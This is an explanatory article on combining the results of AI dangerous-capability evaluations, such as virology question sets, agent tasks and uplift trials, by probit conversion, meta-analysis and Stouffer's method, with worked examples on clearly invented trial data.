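# Pooling dangerous-capability test results on the probit scale

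## Why results from separate danger tests are combined, and the statistics needed

Pooling dangerous-capability test results on the probit scale means converting the results of several tests of one AI model to a common unit based on the normal distribution (the bell curve), then combining them with weights into one estimate or verdict. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers run several of these tests before they release a model, chiefly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. They want to know whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

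According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington research institute, a model's danger depends on how far it shortens a particular person's or group's path to a specific harm, given the skills, money and materials they already have. A high test score alone therefore does not show that a model is dangerous. Safe tests cannot reproduce the whole path, so developers test parts of it in several formats and then have to decide what the results show together.

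### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The model answers a fixed list of questions, and its score is the share it gets right. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both use a set from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on troubleshooting virology experiments. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's abilities and risks, has 322 questions. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Under that rule, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. Scores from people who took the same test as the model form a human baseline.

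In an agent task, the model works with tools over many steps and submits a finished product. One such task, which Dyno Therapeutics built and Anthropic uses, gives the model RNA sequences with a measured score for each. The model must predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. It gets two hours of tool use and makes eight separate attempts.

An uplift trial compares how often people with AI help and people without it succeed at a task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices five tasks to complete in a laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they tend to cover one model each, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology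 Tasks* (2026) notes of the trials Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers, working with the model towards a harmful goal, and then rate how much it helped. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic had experts rate uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist gave it 0.

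*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a trade-off among test formats. Automated tests are quick but often give only a partial view of what a model can do, while red-teaming and uplift trials take longer and give evidence closer to real conditions. Developers therefore mix the formats, and leave out the expensive ones when they think a model is behind the frontier.

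### One model's scores, and why averaging fails

Claude Sonnet 5 was such a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it contains automated biology tests only, with no uplift trial and no red-teaming. Some of the results:

| Test | What the score measures | Claude Sonnet 5 | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology question set | Share of questions answered correctly | 0.45 | 0.221, the experts' average |
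| Long virology task | Marks on a grading rubric | 0.79 | 0.80, a level Anthropic chose |
| RNA task, prediction | Rank correlation with laboratory measurements | Above the 90th percentile of 57 people | Their 75th percentile |
| RNA task, design | Measured function of the best new sequence | Not above the 75th percentile | Their 75th percentile |

The model scored 0.45 and 0.79 on the two tests, beating one yardstick by 0.229 and missing the other by 0.01. Averaging hides the miss, because the mean score is 0.62 and the mean yardstick is 0.51, so the model seems to have passed comfortably. The large surplus outweighs the small shortfall only because both scores run from 0 to 1. One score is a share of questions and the other a share of marks, so there is no reason to treat a tenth of one as equal to a tenth of the other.

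Even within a single test, equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in ability. Moving from 0.89 to 0.99 eliminates nearly all the remaining errors, while moving from 0.45 to 0.55 eliminates less than a fifth of them. The probit conversion is used largely to account for this difference.

The tests also use different kinds of comparison. One uses the experts' average, and another uses 0.80, a developer's judgement of what counts as notable. The RNA task uses a rank among 57 job-market participants whom Dyno had tested since 2018, and a rank depends on who else took the test. Another of Sonnet 5's tests, on predicting which modified viral shells will assemble, has no human baseline and instead uses the score of an older piece of software.

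On some tests a lower score is better, so adding their raw scores to the others would count worse performance as greater capability. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes one such biology test, on predicting mutations, where the model scored 13.13 and missed the indicative threshold of 9.40.

The tests also serve different purposes. Anthropic uses the question set and the long task as evidence on whether a model can help people with basic training produce known weapons. It uses the RNA task as evidence on whether a model can stand in for the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. Its policy has a separate threshold for each ability, and an average across both kinds of evidence would not show whether a model has either one.

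A plain average also doesn't account for how certain each result is. Anthropic attributes the 0.79 partly to answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards. It also reports that an outside database's limits on the model's requests affected about 3% of trials. Anthropic does not consider the shortfall meaningful. A result that depends on details like these should perhaps count for less, but working out how much less requires some statistics.

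### The statistics needed

Every score from a finite test is partly luck. The same model would have scored a little higher or lower on a different set of questions of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of this variation over many repeats of the test with fresh questions. For a proportion *p* on *n* independent questions, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% on the 322 virology questions, with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. On a different set of only 60 questions, it scored 63.33%, with a standard error of about 6.2 points.

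The normal distribution is the bell-shaped curve that errors tend to follow when they are the sum of many small, independent chance effects, as in a long test. It is defined by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures spread. About 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and 95% within 1.96. Astra's result of 55.78%, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 61%. Subtracting the mean from a normal quantity and dividing by the standard deviation puts it on the standard normal scale, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Tests with different original units can then be compared on the same scale. The normal approximation is poor when there are very few successes or failures.

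Hong and colleagues' trial had this problem. Its main question was how many novices would complete a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 did (6.6%). The null hypothesis is the claim of no effect that a test is designed to challenge, here that AI access makes no difference to completion. If it is true, the nine people who finished would have done so in either group, and random assignment alone determined which group they were in. Four or more of the nine would then be in the AI group about 76% of the time.

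That figure is the one-sided p-value, which Hong and colleagues give as 0.759. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as favourable to the suspected effect as the one observed. It is one-sided because it tests for an effect in one direction only, that AI helps. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. On one of the individual tasks, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the comparison group, and the p-value was 0.059, just above that threshold.

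Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The actual rates were far lower, and they calculate that this left the trial only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. The p-value of 0.759 is therefore little reassurance that AI is harmless. It also does not mean there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference.

One remedy for small studies is meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies of the same question. The analyst converts each result to a common unit, gives more weight to the more precise ones, and estimates both the average effect and how much the results differ beyond what chance would produce. Researchers already do this for other effects of AI. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which presents an automated system for meta-analysis, pools experiments on how persuasive language models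 are. The pooled difference is small, at 0.143 standard deviations, but its 95% interval (0.059 to 0.226) excludes zero.

### What pooling could add

One reason to combine test results is to get a more precise estimate. If several tests measure the same thing, independently and equally well, the standard error of their average is the single-test standard error divided by the square root of the number of tests, so averaging four tests halves the standard error.

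When Hong and colleagues analysed completion of the core sequence alone in their trial, the risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's) was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. They then fitted a model to all five tasks together, using the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For the same core sequence, this gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling reduced the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom from about eleven to about three and a half. It also moved the estimate from AI slightly lowering the success rate to slightly raising it. Both intervals still include no effect, and the narrower one relies on the assumption that AI help works somewhat alike across the tasks. The researchers also planned the pooled analysis only after the trial, because completion rates had been so low, which is a reason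 to trust it less than the main result.

The second gain from pooling is a stated rule for combining results. OpenAI comes closest to having one in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra's ability to help novices. It ran four tests, found three above their indicative thresholds, and decided as a precaution to treat the model as having High capability, the level at which its policy requires safeguards. But a count ignores how far each score is from its threshold, and it gives a 60-question test the same weight as a 322-question one. A single scoring decision can also change the count. OpenAI reports each score both as the model earned it and with refusals to answer counted as correct. Two of the four scores were above their thresholds as earned. Counting refusals as correct raised a third from 63.33% to 90.00%, above its threshold of 80%.

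Anthropic relies more on overall judgement. It calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for deciding about models as strong as Claude Mythos 5.1, and it relied on the red-teamers' accounts of the model's weaknesses. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but objects to how much it depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on the next model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls these determinations "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of them are right but still wants to know what higher number would have triggered the next threshold.

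Writing down a pooling rule before the scores come in would put the choice of tests and weights on record, and a critic could redo the calculation with different ones. Someone would still have to use judgement to make those choices.

### What pooling cannot repair

Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that pushes every test score the same way. Sonnet 5's card contains a likely example. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, saved at different points in training, and reported the highest score on each test. This makes sense for estimating the upper limit of the model's capability, but it also means that luck somewhat inflates every reported score.

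Suppose three equally able snapshots of a model take each test, with independent errors, and the best score is kept. That score will lie, on average, about 0.85 standard errors above the model's true level. If the true level is exactly at the benchmark, a single test will wrongly place the model significantly above it (at the 0.05 level) about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Pooling four such tests halves the random error but leaves the bias unchanged, so the false alarm rate rises to about 50%, and adding more tests raises it further. Real snapshots differ in ability and share many of their errors, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate Anthropic's bias.

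Shared error can also make a model look less capable than it is, which is the worse direction for a safety decision. This happens when elicitation is weak, meaning that too little effort goes into bringing out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and removal of refusals. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound for this reason. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 estimates that the people who took the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources. If a developer's elicitation is equally weak on every test, pooling will produce a precise figure that is too low.

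Tests can also differ from real-world conditions in the same way. CSIS compares two uplift studies. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, Hong and colleagues' trial, people had to carry out the work, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed it. Ten more studies of written protocols would estimate the first effect very precisely, but they would not show whether AI helps people carry out the work.

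### Whether anyone uses the method

The biology assessments in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra do not use probit conversion or Stouffer's method, the standard way of adding up test statistics from independent studies. Each card reports its tests one by one and reaches its conclusion by judgement or by counting. These are only three cards from two developers, so other evaluators may have pooled results this way. Still, probit pooling is best understood as a method assembled from standard statistics that could be applied to these tests, not as established practice in the field. Some indices do combine several biology tests into one ability score, but they work differently.

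Hong and colleagues fitted the most similar model, which covers five tasks. It uses logistic regression, which is closely related to the probit approach, and combines results from a single trial, in which the same novices worked in one laboratory over the same eight weeks. Combining results from a question set, an agent task and another group's uplift trial is much harder.

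## Converting test results to the normal (probit) scale

The probit of a proportion *p* is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left. It is written probit(*p*) = Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below *z*. A success rate of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.5% has a probit of 1.96. Rates below 50% have negative probits, so 2.5% becomes −1.96. Toxicologists developed the function in the 1930s to study how a pesticide's concentration affects the share of pests it kills.

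The conversion stretches both ends of the scale. An increase from 0.45 to 0.55 is 0.25 probit units, while an increase from 0.89 to 0.99 is 1.10.

The usual justification involves a hidden quantity. Suppose that every attempt at a task has some quality that nobody observes directly. It varies from attempt to attempt along a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the attempt succeeds when the quality passes a cutoff *c*. The success rate is then *p* = Φ(μ − *c*), so probit(*p*) = μ − *c*. This number depends both on how good the attempts are and on how hard the task is. But if two groups attempt the same task, they face the same cutoff, and it drops out when one probit is subtracted from the other:

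probit(*p*₁) − probit(*p*₂) = μ₁ − μ₂

The probit difference therefore estimates the gap between the two groups' average qualities, in standard deviations. If 60% of people succeed with AI help and 40% succeed without it, the first group's average is 0.25 standard deviations above the cutoff and the second group's is 0.25 below it, so the averages differ by about half a standard deviation.

Other fields have long used this subtraction. In experiments on perception and memory, people report whether a signal was present, and psychologists measure their sensitivity by *d'*, the probit of the hit rate minus the probit of the false alarm rate. *Recovering the variance of d' from hit and false alarm statistics* (Botella and Suero, 2019) explains how to include such results in meta-analyses. The statistical package metafor's manual page *Calculate Effect Sizes and Outcome Measures* lists the "probit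 transformed risk difference" as an estimate of the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. This estimate lets analysts combine trials that count successes with trials that report average scores.

That use depends on the hidden quantity being normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and AI help could easily change the spread. Suppose unaided attempts average one standard deviation below the cutoff, so that 16% succeed, and AI help leaves the average unchanged but doubles the standard deviation, because it rescues some people and misleads others. Then 31% succeed, and the probit difference is 0.5, although the average attempt is no better. A general improvement could produce the same success counts. The extra successes are real, and a safety assessor would care about them, but it would be wrong to describe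 them as "half a standard deviation of uplift".

### Success rates, ranks and p-values

A *z* of 1 can come from a model that succeeds on 84% of its attempts, from a model that scores higher than 84% of the people who took the test, or from an experiment with a one-sided p-value of 0.16. The average of these three *z* values would have no meaning.

The probit of a success rate, *z*, is the distance between the typical attempt and the cutoff for success. It changes if the task gets easier, even if the model stays the same. Measuring an effect requires subtracting the probit of another success rate on the same task from *z*.

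When a result is a rank, *z* is the model's position among people, measured in standard deviations of their scores. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos scored above the 75th percentile of human experts in biology. If experts' scores follow a normal curve, the model is at least 0.67 standard deviations above their mean. To reach that rank, a model might need a success rate of 30% on a test that experts find very hard, or 95% on an easy one. The same performance would rank higher among beginners.

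A one-sided p-value converts to *z* = Φ⁻¹(1 − p-value), which grows with both the sample size and the size of the effect. Success rates of 60% and 40% give a *z* of about 1.8 with 40 people in each group and about 5.6 with 400, although the probit difference is 0.51 in both cases. The analyst therefore needs the group sizes to recover an effect size from a p-value. In metafor's example, a two-sided p-value of 0.018 from two groups of 20 corresponds to a standardized mean difference of 0.77. With 80 in each group, the same p-value would correspond to only about 0.38.

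Different kinds of results need to be pooled separately. Stouffer's method combines *z* values converted from p-values, while a meta-analysis of effect sizes combines probit differences. A rank can't be used in either without more information, such as the individual scores of the people it is based on.

### The standard error of a probit

The conversion magnifies or shrinks the chance error in a success rate, depending on where the rate lies. The slope of Φ at *z* is the height of the normal curve there, φ(*z*). A small change in *z* therefore changes *p* by φ(*z*) times as much, and a small change in *p* changes *z* by 1/φ(*z*) times as much. The variance of an observed rate on *n* independent attempts is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Dividing by the square of the slope gives the variance of its probit:

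Var(*z*) ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* × φ(*z*)²)

This is the delta method, which treats the curve as a straight line over the range of likely error. *A sensitivity analysis framework for the treatment effect measure* uses the same approximation for a general family of effect measures in randomised trials, provided both groups are large.

The formula gives a variance of 1.57/*n* at a success rate of 50% and 13.9/*n* at 99%. The variance at 99% is thus about nine times as large on the probit scale, even though it is only 1/25 as large on the raw scale.

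For two independent groups, the variance of the probit difference is the sum of the two variances. When a model is compared with a fixed threshold chosen by a developer, only the model's variance counts. On the 60-question test, GPT-6 Astra's score without credit for refusals is 0.50 probit units below OpenAI's threshold, with a standard error of 0.17. Counting refusals as correct puts it 0.44 above. The choice of how to score refusals therefore moves the result by more than five standard errors, and formulas for sampling error do not account for this shift.

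### Three invented uplift trials

The following data are invented. Three uplift trials test the same AI model, each on a different task, with equal numbers of people working with and without AI help.

| Invented trial | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Probit difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0.507 | 0.284 |
| B | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.317 | 0.275 |
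| C | 21 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.524 | 0.332 |

For Trial A, the success rates are 0.6 and 0.4, with probits of 0.2533 and −0.2533. The difference is 0.5067. The normal curve has the same height at both points, φ(0.2533) = 0.3863, which squared is 0.1493. The variance of each probit is 0.6 × 0.4 / (40 × 0.1493) = 0.0402. The two variances add to 0.0804, so the standard error of the difference is √0.0804 = 0.284. An approximate 95% interval is 0.507 ± 1.96 × 0.284, or −0.05 to 1.06.

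The interval for B runs from −0.22 to 0.86, and the interval for C runs from −0.13 to 1.18. All three intervals include zero, so none of these invented trials would establish uplift by itself at the 5% level, though every estimate is positive.

In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the same calculation gives a probit difference of 0.36 (standard error 0.21) for growing cells and −0.12 (standard error 0.33) for the core sequence of tasks. The same people took part in both comparisons. The second estimate is less precise because the success rates are so close to zero.

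The binomial variance in the formula also assumes independent attempts. This is usually reasonable when each person makes one attempt, even if some people are much better than others. When each person makes several attempts, differences between people increase the variance, and Botella and Suero show how. Suppose ten people attempt ten tasks each, with personal success rates that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Treating the results as 100 independent attempts gives a standard error of 5 points for the overall rate, but the correct standard error is 7.8. A developer makes the same mistake by putting every question to a model ten times and counting each answer as a new question.

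Even with independent attempts, the normal approximation may be poor in small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the approximation, for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It found that intervals from resampling the data also performed poorly, while Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical ones were much more reliable. The invented trials have 30 to 50 people per group, so their standard errors are rough.

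### Scores of 0% and 100%

The probit of 1 is infinity and the probit of 0 is minus infinity, so a model that answers every question correctly has no usable *z* until someone adjusts the score. Botella and Suero describe two common corrections. One adds half a success and half a failure to every score. The other changes only the extreme scores, replacing 0 successes with half a success and *n* successes with *n* − ½. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*, which sets out the methods of an international survey called the Global Flourishing Study, instead limits every proportion to the range from 1/*n* to 1 − 1/*n* before a similar conversion.

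| Correction | Probit for 20 of 20 | Probit for 100 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Add half a success and half a failure | 1.98 | 2.58 |
| Replace *n* successes with *n* − ½ | 1.96 | 2.58 |
| Cap the proportion at 1 − 1/*n* | 1.64 | 2.33 |

A model that would never fail on questions of this kind gets 1.98 from a 20-question test and 2.58 from a 100-question test, and the difference comes entirely from the number of questions. The same problem occurs on ordinary benchmarks. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether models offer help that users have not asked for, adjusts its scores to keep them finite because several small models hit the limits on one part of the test.

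A perfect score supports a lower bound on a model's true success rate. If that rate were below 86%, the model would have less than a 5% chance of getting 20 out of 20. A score of 20 out of 20 therefore supports a probit of at least 1.08, and 100 out of 100 supports at least 1.89, but neither sets an upper limit. A Bayesian calculation can supply one, but that limit depends on its starting assumptions. If all success rates from 0 to 1 are assumed equally likely beforehand, 20 out of 20 gives a median probit of 1.85 and a 95% interval from 0.99 to 3.03. The interval extends much further above the median than below it, so a single standard error describes it badly.

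In uplift trials, the problem tends to be a success rate of zero, because dangerous tasks are hard and perhaps nobody succeeds without AI. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed with AI and 0 of 40 without it. Adding half a success and half a failure to each group gives a probit difference of 1.02, while capping gives 0.68. If the comparison group had 400 people and still no successes, the first correction would give 1.80. Some of that increase is legitimate, since 0 of 400 is better evidence of a very low rate than 0 of 40, but the exact figure depends on the analyst's choice to add half a success.

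A p-value is more robust here because it needs no correction. With 4 successes in 80 people, the probability that random assignment would put all four in the AI group is 0.058. For trials with empty cells, pooling p-values or fitting a model to the raw counts may be better than relying on a probit difference. An analyst who does use a correction should report the pooled result under at least two different corrections.

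### Guessing, ranks above everyone, and partial credit

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores about 25%, but the hidden-quantity picture allows success rates down to zero. The standard correction assumes that the model either can answer a question or guesses at random. If *g* is the chance of guessing correctly, the share of questions it can answer is (*p* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), and the analyst takes the probit of that. A score of 70% becomes 60%, and a score of 40% becomes 20%. Because the correction magnifies errors, the analyst must divide the standard error by 1 − *g* as well as by φ.

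Rosenthal and Rubin's proportion index handles guessing differently, by converting any score to its equivalent on a two-option test, where chance is always 50%. For a proportion correct *p* on a test with *k* options, the index is *p*(*k* − 1)/(1 + *p*(*k* − 2)), according to *How to define Rosenthal & Rubin's Proportion Index?*, a post on a meta-analysis mailing list. Scores of 70% and 40% on a four-option test become 87.5% and 66.7%.

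The choice of guessing correction affects the result. If a model scores 70% on a four-option test and people average 40%, the probit difference is 0.78 with no correction, 1.09 with the standard one and 0.72 with Rosenthal and Rubin's index. The standard correction fits the hidden-quantity picture best, but it assumes blind guessing, and people who can rule out one or two wrong options do not guess blindly. It also turns a score below chance into a negative number, which has no probit. The choice matters little on tests where blind guessing rarely works. Under the virology question set's all-or-nothing scoring, randomly ticking five statements would succeed about once in 32 tries.

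Ranks also have a ceiling. Suppose a model beats all 57 people in the human baseline for the RNA task. Adding half a person at each end puts it at 57.5/58 of the way up, a *z* of 2.38. If it had beaten 570 people, the same rule would give 3.13. Neither number depends on whether the model won narrowly or by a wide margin. Again, the analyst can defend only a bound. If the 57 are a random sample of their profession, the analyst can be 95% confident that the model is above at least 95% of that profession. The people's actual scores would be more useful, because the analyst could then measure the model's lead in standard deviations. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 doesn't give even an exact rank, only "above the 90th percentile", which means that *z* exceeds 1.28.

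Partial-credit scores cause a subtler error. Sonnet 5's 0.79 on the long virology task is a share of rubric marks, not a success rate. The probit formula still gives a value, 0.81, but it's unclear which *n* to use. Suppose a model averages 0.79 over 20 runs on a 100-item rubric. Using *n* = 100 gives a standard error of 0.041 for one run, but wrongly treats the items as independent. Using *n* = 20 gives 0.091 for the average, which would be right if every run earned either full marks or none, and is about the largest value possible for scores between 0 and 1. If the runs' marks actually have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average is 0.022.

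It is better not to use the probit for such scores. If a comparison group took the same task, the analyst can compute a standardized mean difference from the means and standard deviations, which under the assumptions above has the same unit as a probit difference. The standard deviation should come from comparable attempts. Repeated runs of one model may vary far less than attempts by different people, and dividing by the smaller spread would greatly exaggerate the difference. Alternatively, the analyst can choose a passing mark in advance and count the runs that reach it. This discards information, and choosing the mark after seeing the scores would let the analyst pick the result.

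### Probit, logit, ratio or raw difference

The main alternative to the probit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). It also assumes a hidden quantity and a cutoff, but with a logistic curve in place of the normal one. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds ratio, which medical researchers use routinely. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simpler measure of uplift, performance with AI divided by performance without it, so that 1 means no uplift. Here are the three invented trials on each scale.

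| Invented trial | Raw difference | Ratio | Logit difference | Probit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

B shows as much uplift as A and more than C by the ratio, but the least uplift on every other scale. The ratio is easy to understand and relates directly to risk: if the number of people attempting an attack stayed the same, a ratio of 1.5 would mean 50% more successful attacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also argues that a ratio allows comparison across different tasks because it has no unit, but this is doubtful when baselines differ. The ratio cannot exceed 2 if half the people succeed without AI, and it is undefined if nobody does. It also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. C shows the largest effect and B the smallest when the ratio is based on failures avoided,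 whereas switching from successes to failures only reverses the sign of a probit or logit difference.

Raw differences are the easiest to interpret and need no correction at 0% or 100%, but they keep the unequal steps that the conversion is meant to remove. The scale hardly matters for judging a single trial. Trial A's estimate is 1.83 standard errors above zero as a raw difference, 1.78 as a logit difference and 1.79 as a probit difference. The choice of scale does matter when the analyst averages effect sizes across tasks of different difficulty.

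Between 20% and 80%, logits are close to 1.6 or 1.7 times probits, so choosing between them changes little except the unit. *Transparent Meta-Analysis*, which pooled studies of ageing and the ability to remember to do things, used the probit as its effect size and found nearly identical effects with odds ratios. The scales differ more at the extremes, where the logit puts near-perfect scores further out because the logistic curve has heavier tails. From a score of 90% to one of 99.9%, the probit grows by a factor of 2.4 and the logit by a factor of 3.1.

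The probit is useful for pooling because it estimates a standardized mean difference directly. Sánchez-Meca, Marín-Martínez and Chacón-Moscoso (2003), in *Effect-Size Indices for Dichotomized Outcomes in Meta-Analysis*, used simulations to compare seven ways of estimating that difference from counts of successes and failures. *Transparent Meta-Analysis* cites their work as showing that the probit underestimates the true effect much less than some older conversions. If all the trials report success counts, the logit would work about as well.

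A large comparison on AI scores points the same way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the possible pairs. They wanted to predict the missing scores from the known ones, and tried seven ways of transforming the scores with each of twelve prediction methods. To test a combination, they hid half of each model's known scores, predicted them from everything else and converted the predictions back to the original scale. They moved scores of 0 and 100 slightly inwards before taking logits or probits. The method they eventually adopted predicts each score from an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark and two factors that all the benchmarks share. Its errors under each transform were:

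| Transform | Median error, as a percentage of the true score |
|---|---|
| Logit | 7.77 |
| Probit | 7.80 |
| Rank among models on the same benchmark | 8.00 |
| None (raw scores) | 8.25 |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 8.84 |
| Square root | 8.95 |
| Logarithm | 9.68 |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the logit, but its lead over the probit is far too small to show that it is better, and the probit did slightly better with some other prediction methods. (They describe the probit as having the heavier tails, but the logit does.) Both beat raw scores by about half a percentage point. The square root and the logarithm, which stretch low scores but compress high ones, did worse than raw scores. This suggests that the benefit comes from treating the top and bottom of the scale alike, and that the exact shape of the curve matters less.

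The evidence is indirect, because predicting a missing benchmark score is a different task from estimating uplift. Most of the scores come from maths, coding, general knowledge and tool-use tests, and testing conditions varied between sources. Still, the comparison supports the working assumption behind probit pooling, which is that scores on different tests relate to each other more simply after the conversion.

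On sets of benchmarks where every model had a score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. In the full set, the main factor was general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rose with it. If danger tests behave similarly, a model's fourth biology score will be partly predictable from its first three, and will add less new information than the test's number of questions suggests.

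## Combining test statistics with Stouffer's method

A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error. Stouffer's method adds the z-statistics from several independent tests, with or without weights, and rescales the sum to give one z-statistic for the whole set. For the three invented uplift trials, the z-statistics are 1.79, 1.15 and 1.58.

Stouffer's method comes from a footnote in *The American Soldier* (1949), a study of US troops during the Second World War by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues. They compared men at camps with and without members of the Women's Army Corps. At each of three levels of education, men at camps with Corps members were more likely to say they would not want a sister to join. The difference was not significant at the 5% level in the two better-educated groups. The researchers then added the three z-statistics and divided by the square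 root of 3 to get 2.17, which was significant. Cousins (2007), in *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values*, quotes a biologist's remark that few statistical methods can have had a more obscure origin. Mosteller and Bush added weights in 1954. Lipták published a general theory in a Hungarian journal in 1958, which several later authors missed. The weighted version is now called Lipták's method, Lipták-Stouffer or the weighted Z-test.

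### Deriving the formula

Suppose that AI help makes no difference in any of *k* independent tests. Each *z* then follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying *z* by a fixed weight *w* multiplies its variance by *w*². The variances of independent quantities add, so the weighted sum Σ(*w* × *z*) has mean 0 and variance Σ*w*². A sum of independent normal quantities is also normal, so dividing this one by its standard deviation gives a standard normal quantity again:

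*Z* = Σ(*w* × *z*) / √Σ*w*²

The one-sided p-value is 1 − Φ(*Z*). With equal weights the formula reduces to Σ*z*/√*k*, so four tests that each give a *z* of 1 combine to a *Z* of 2. If the tests are correlated, the variance of the sum is no longer Σ*w*² and the formula fails.

The three invented *z* values add up to 4.52. Dividing by √3 gives *Z* = 2.61, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0045, or 0.009 two-sided. The trials' separate two-sided p-values are 0.07, 0.25 and 0.11, so counting significant results would give zero out of three. McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call that kind of vote counting unacceptable in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews.

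The 0.0045 is a little too small, because the trials are small and the normal approximation is rough. Exact tests, calculated from random assignment as for Hong and colleagues' core sequence, give one-sided p-values of about 0.06, 0.18 and 0.10. Putting those into the formula gives a *Z* of about 2.2 and a p-value of 0.015. This is too large, because exact p-values from small counts are somewhat too large and combining them accumulates the error from each trial. Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2024), in *Federated Epidemic Surveillance*, found the same problem when combining p-values from hospitals and counties, and derived a correction term for it. For the invented trials, adding up the excess successes within each trial and applying a single correction to the total gives about 0.007. The conclusion still holds, but 0.0045 is not accurate to four decimal places.

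### Why two-sided p-values will not do

A two-sided p-value measures how far a result is from zero, but not in which direction. Suppose AI users do much better than the comparison group in one invented trial (*z* = 2.5) and much worse in another (*z* = −2.5). Both two-sided p-values are 0.012. The correct combined *Z* is 0, but an analyst who converts the p-values as if they were one-sided gets two *z* values of 2.24 and a combined p-value of 0.0008 for uplift.

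*Optimally weighted Z-test is a powerful method for combining probabilities* (Zaykin, 2011) explains how to convert two-sided p-values to one-sided ones before combining them. The analyst halves the p-value if the effect is in the suspected direction, and otherwise takes one minus half of it. After combining, the analyst can double the smaller tail to get a two-sided result. The conversion requires knowing the direction of every effect, so a result reported only as "p = 0.03" can't be used.

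Reports often give a bound such as "p < 0.01" instead of an exact value. *Blood circulating cell-free mitochondrial DNA as a potential biomarker*, a meta-analysis of studies of depression, asked the original researchers for the exact value and used 0.01 if they did not supply it. Using the bound is cautious when the aim is to avoid claiming an effect that isn't there, but it is the less cautious choice in a danger assessment because it makes the evidence of uplift look weaker than it was.

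### Choosing the weights

Any weights fixed in advance keep the false alarm rate at its stated level. They are used to increase power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Lipták's rule weights each *z* in proportion to the effect expected in that test divided by the standard error. The expected effects are seldom known, but if they are assumed equal, the weight becomes one over the standard error. If only the sample sizes are available, their square roots are a good substitute.

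| Weight | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C | *Z* (invented data) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.61 | 0.0045 |
| Square root of sample size | 8.9 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 2.57 | 0.0051 |
| One over standard error | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.59 | 0.0048 |
| Sample size | 80 | 100 | 60 | 2.50 | 0.0063 |

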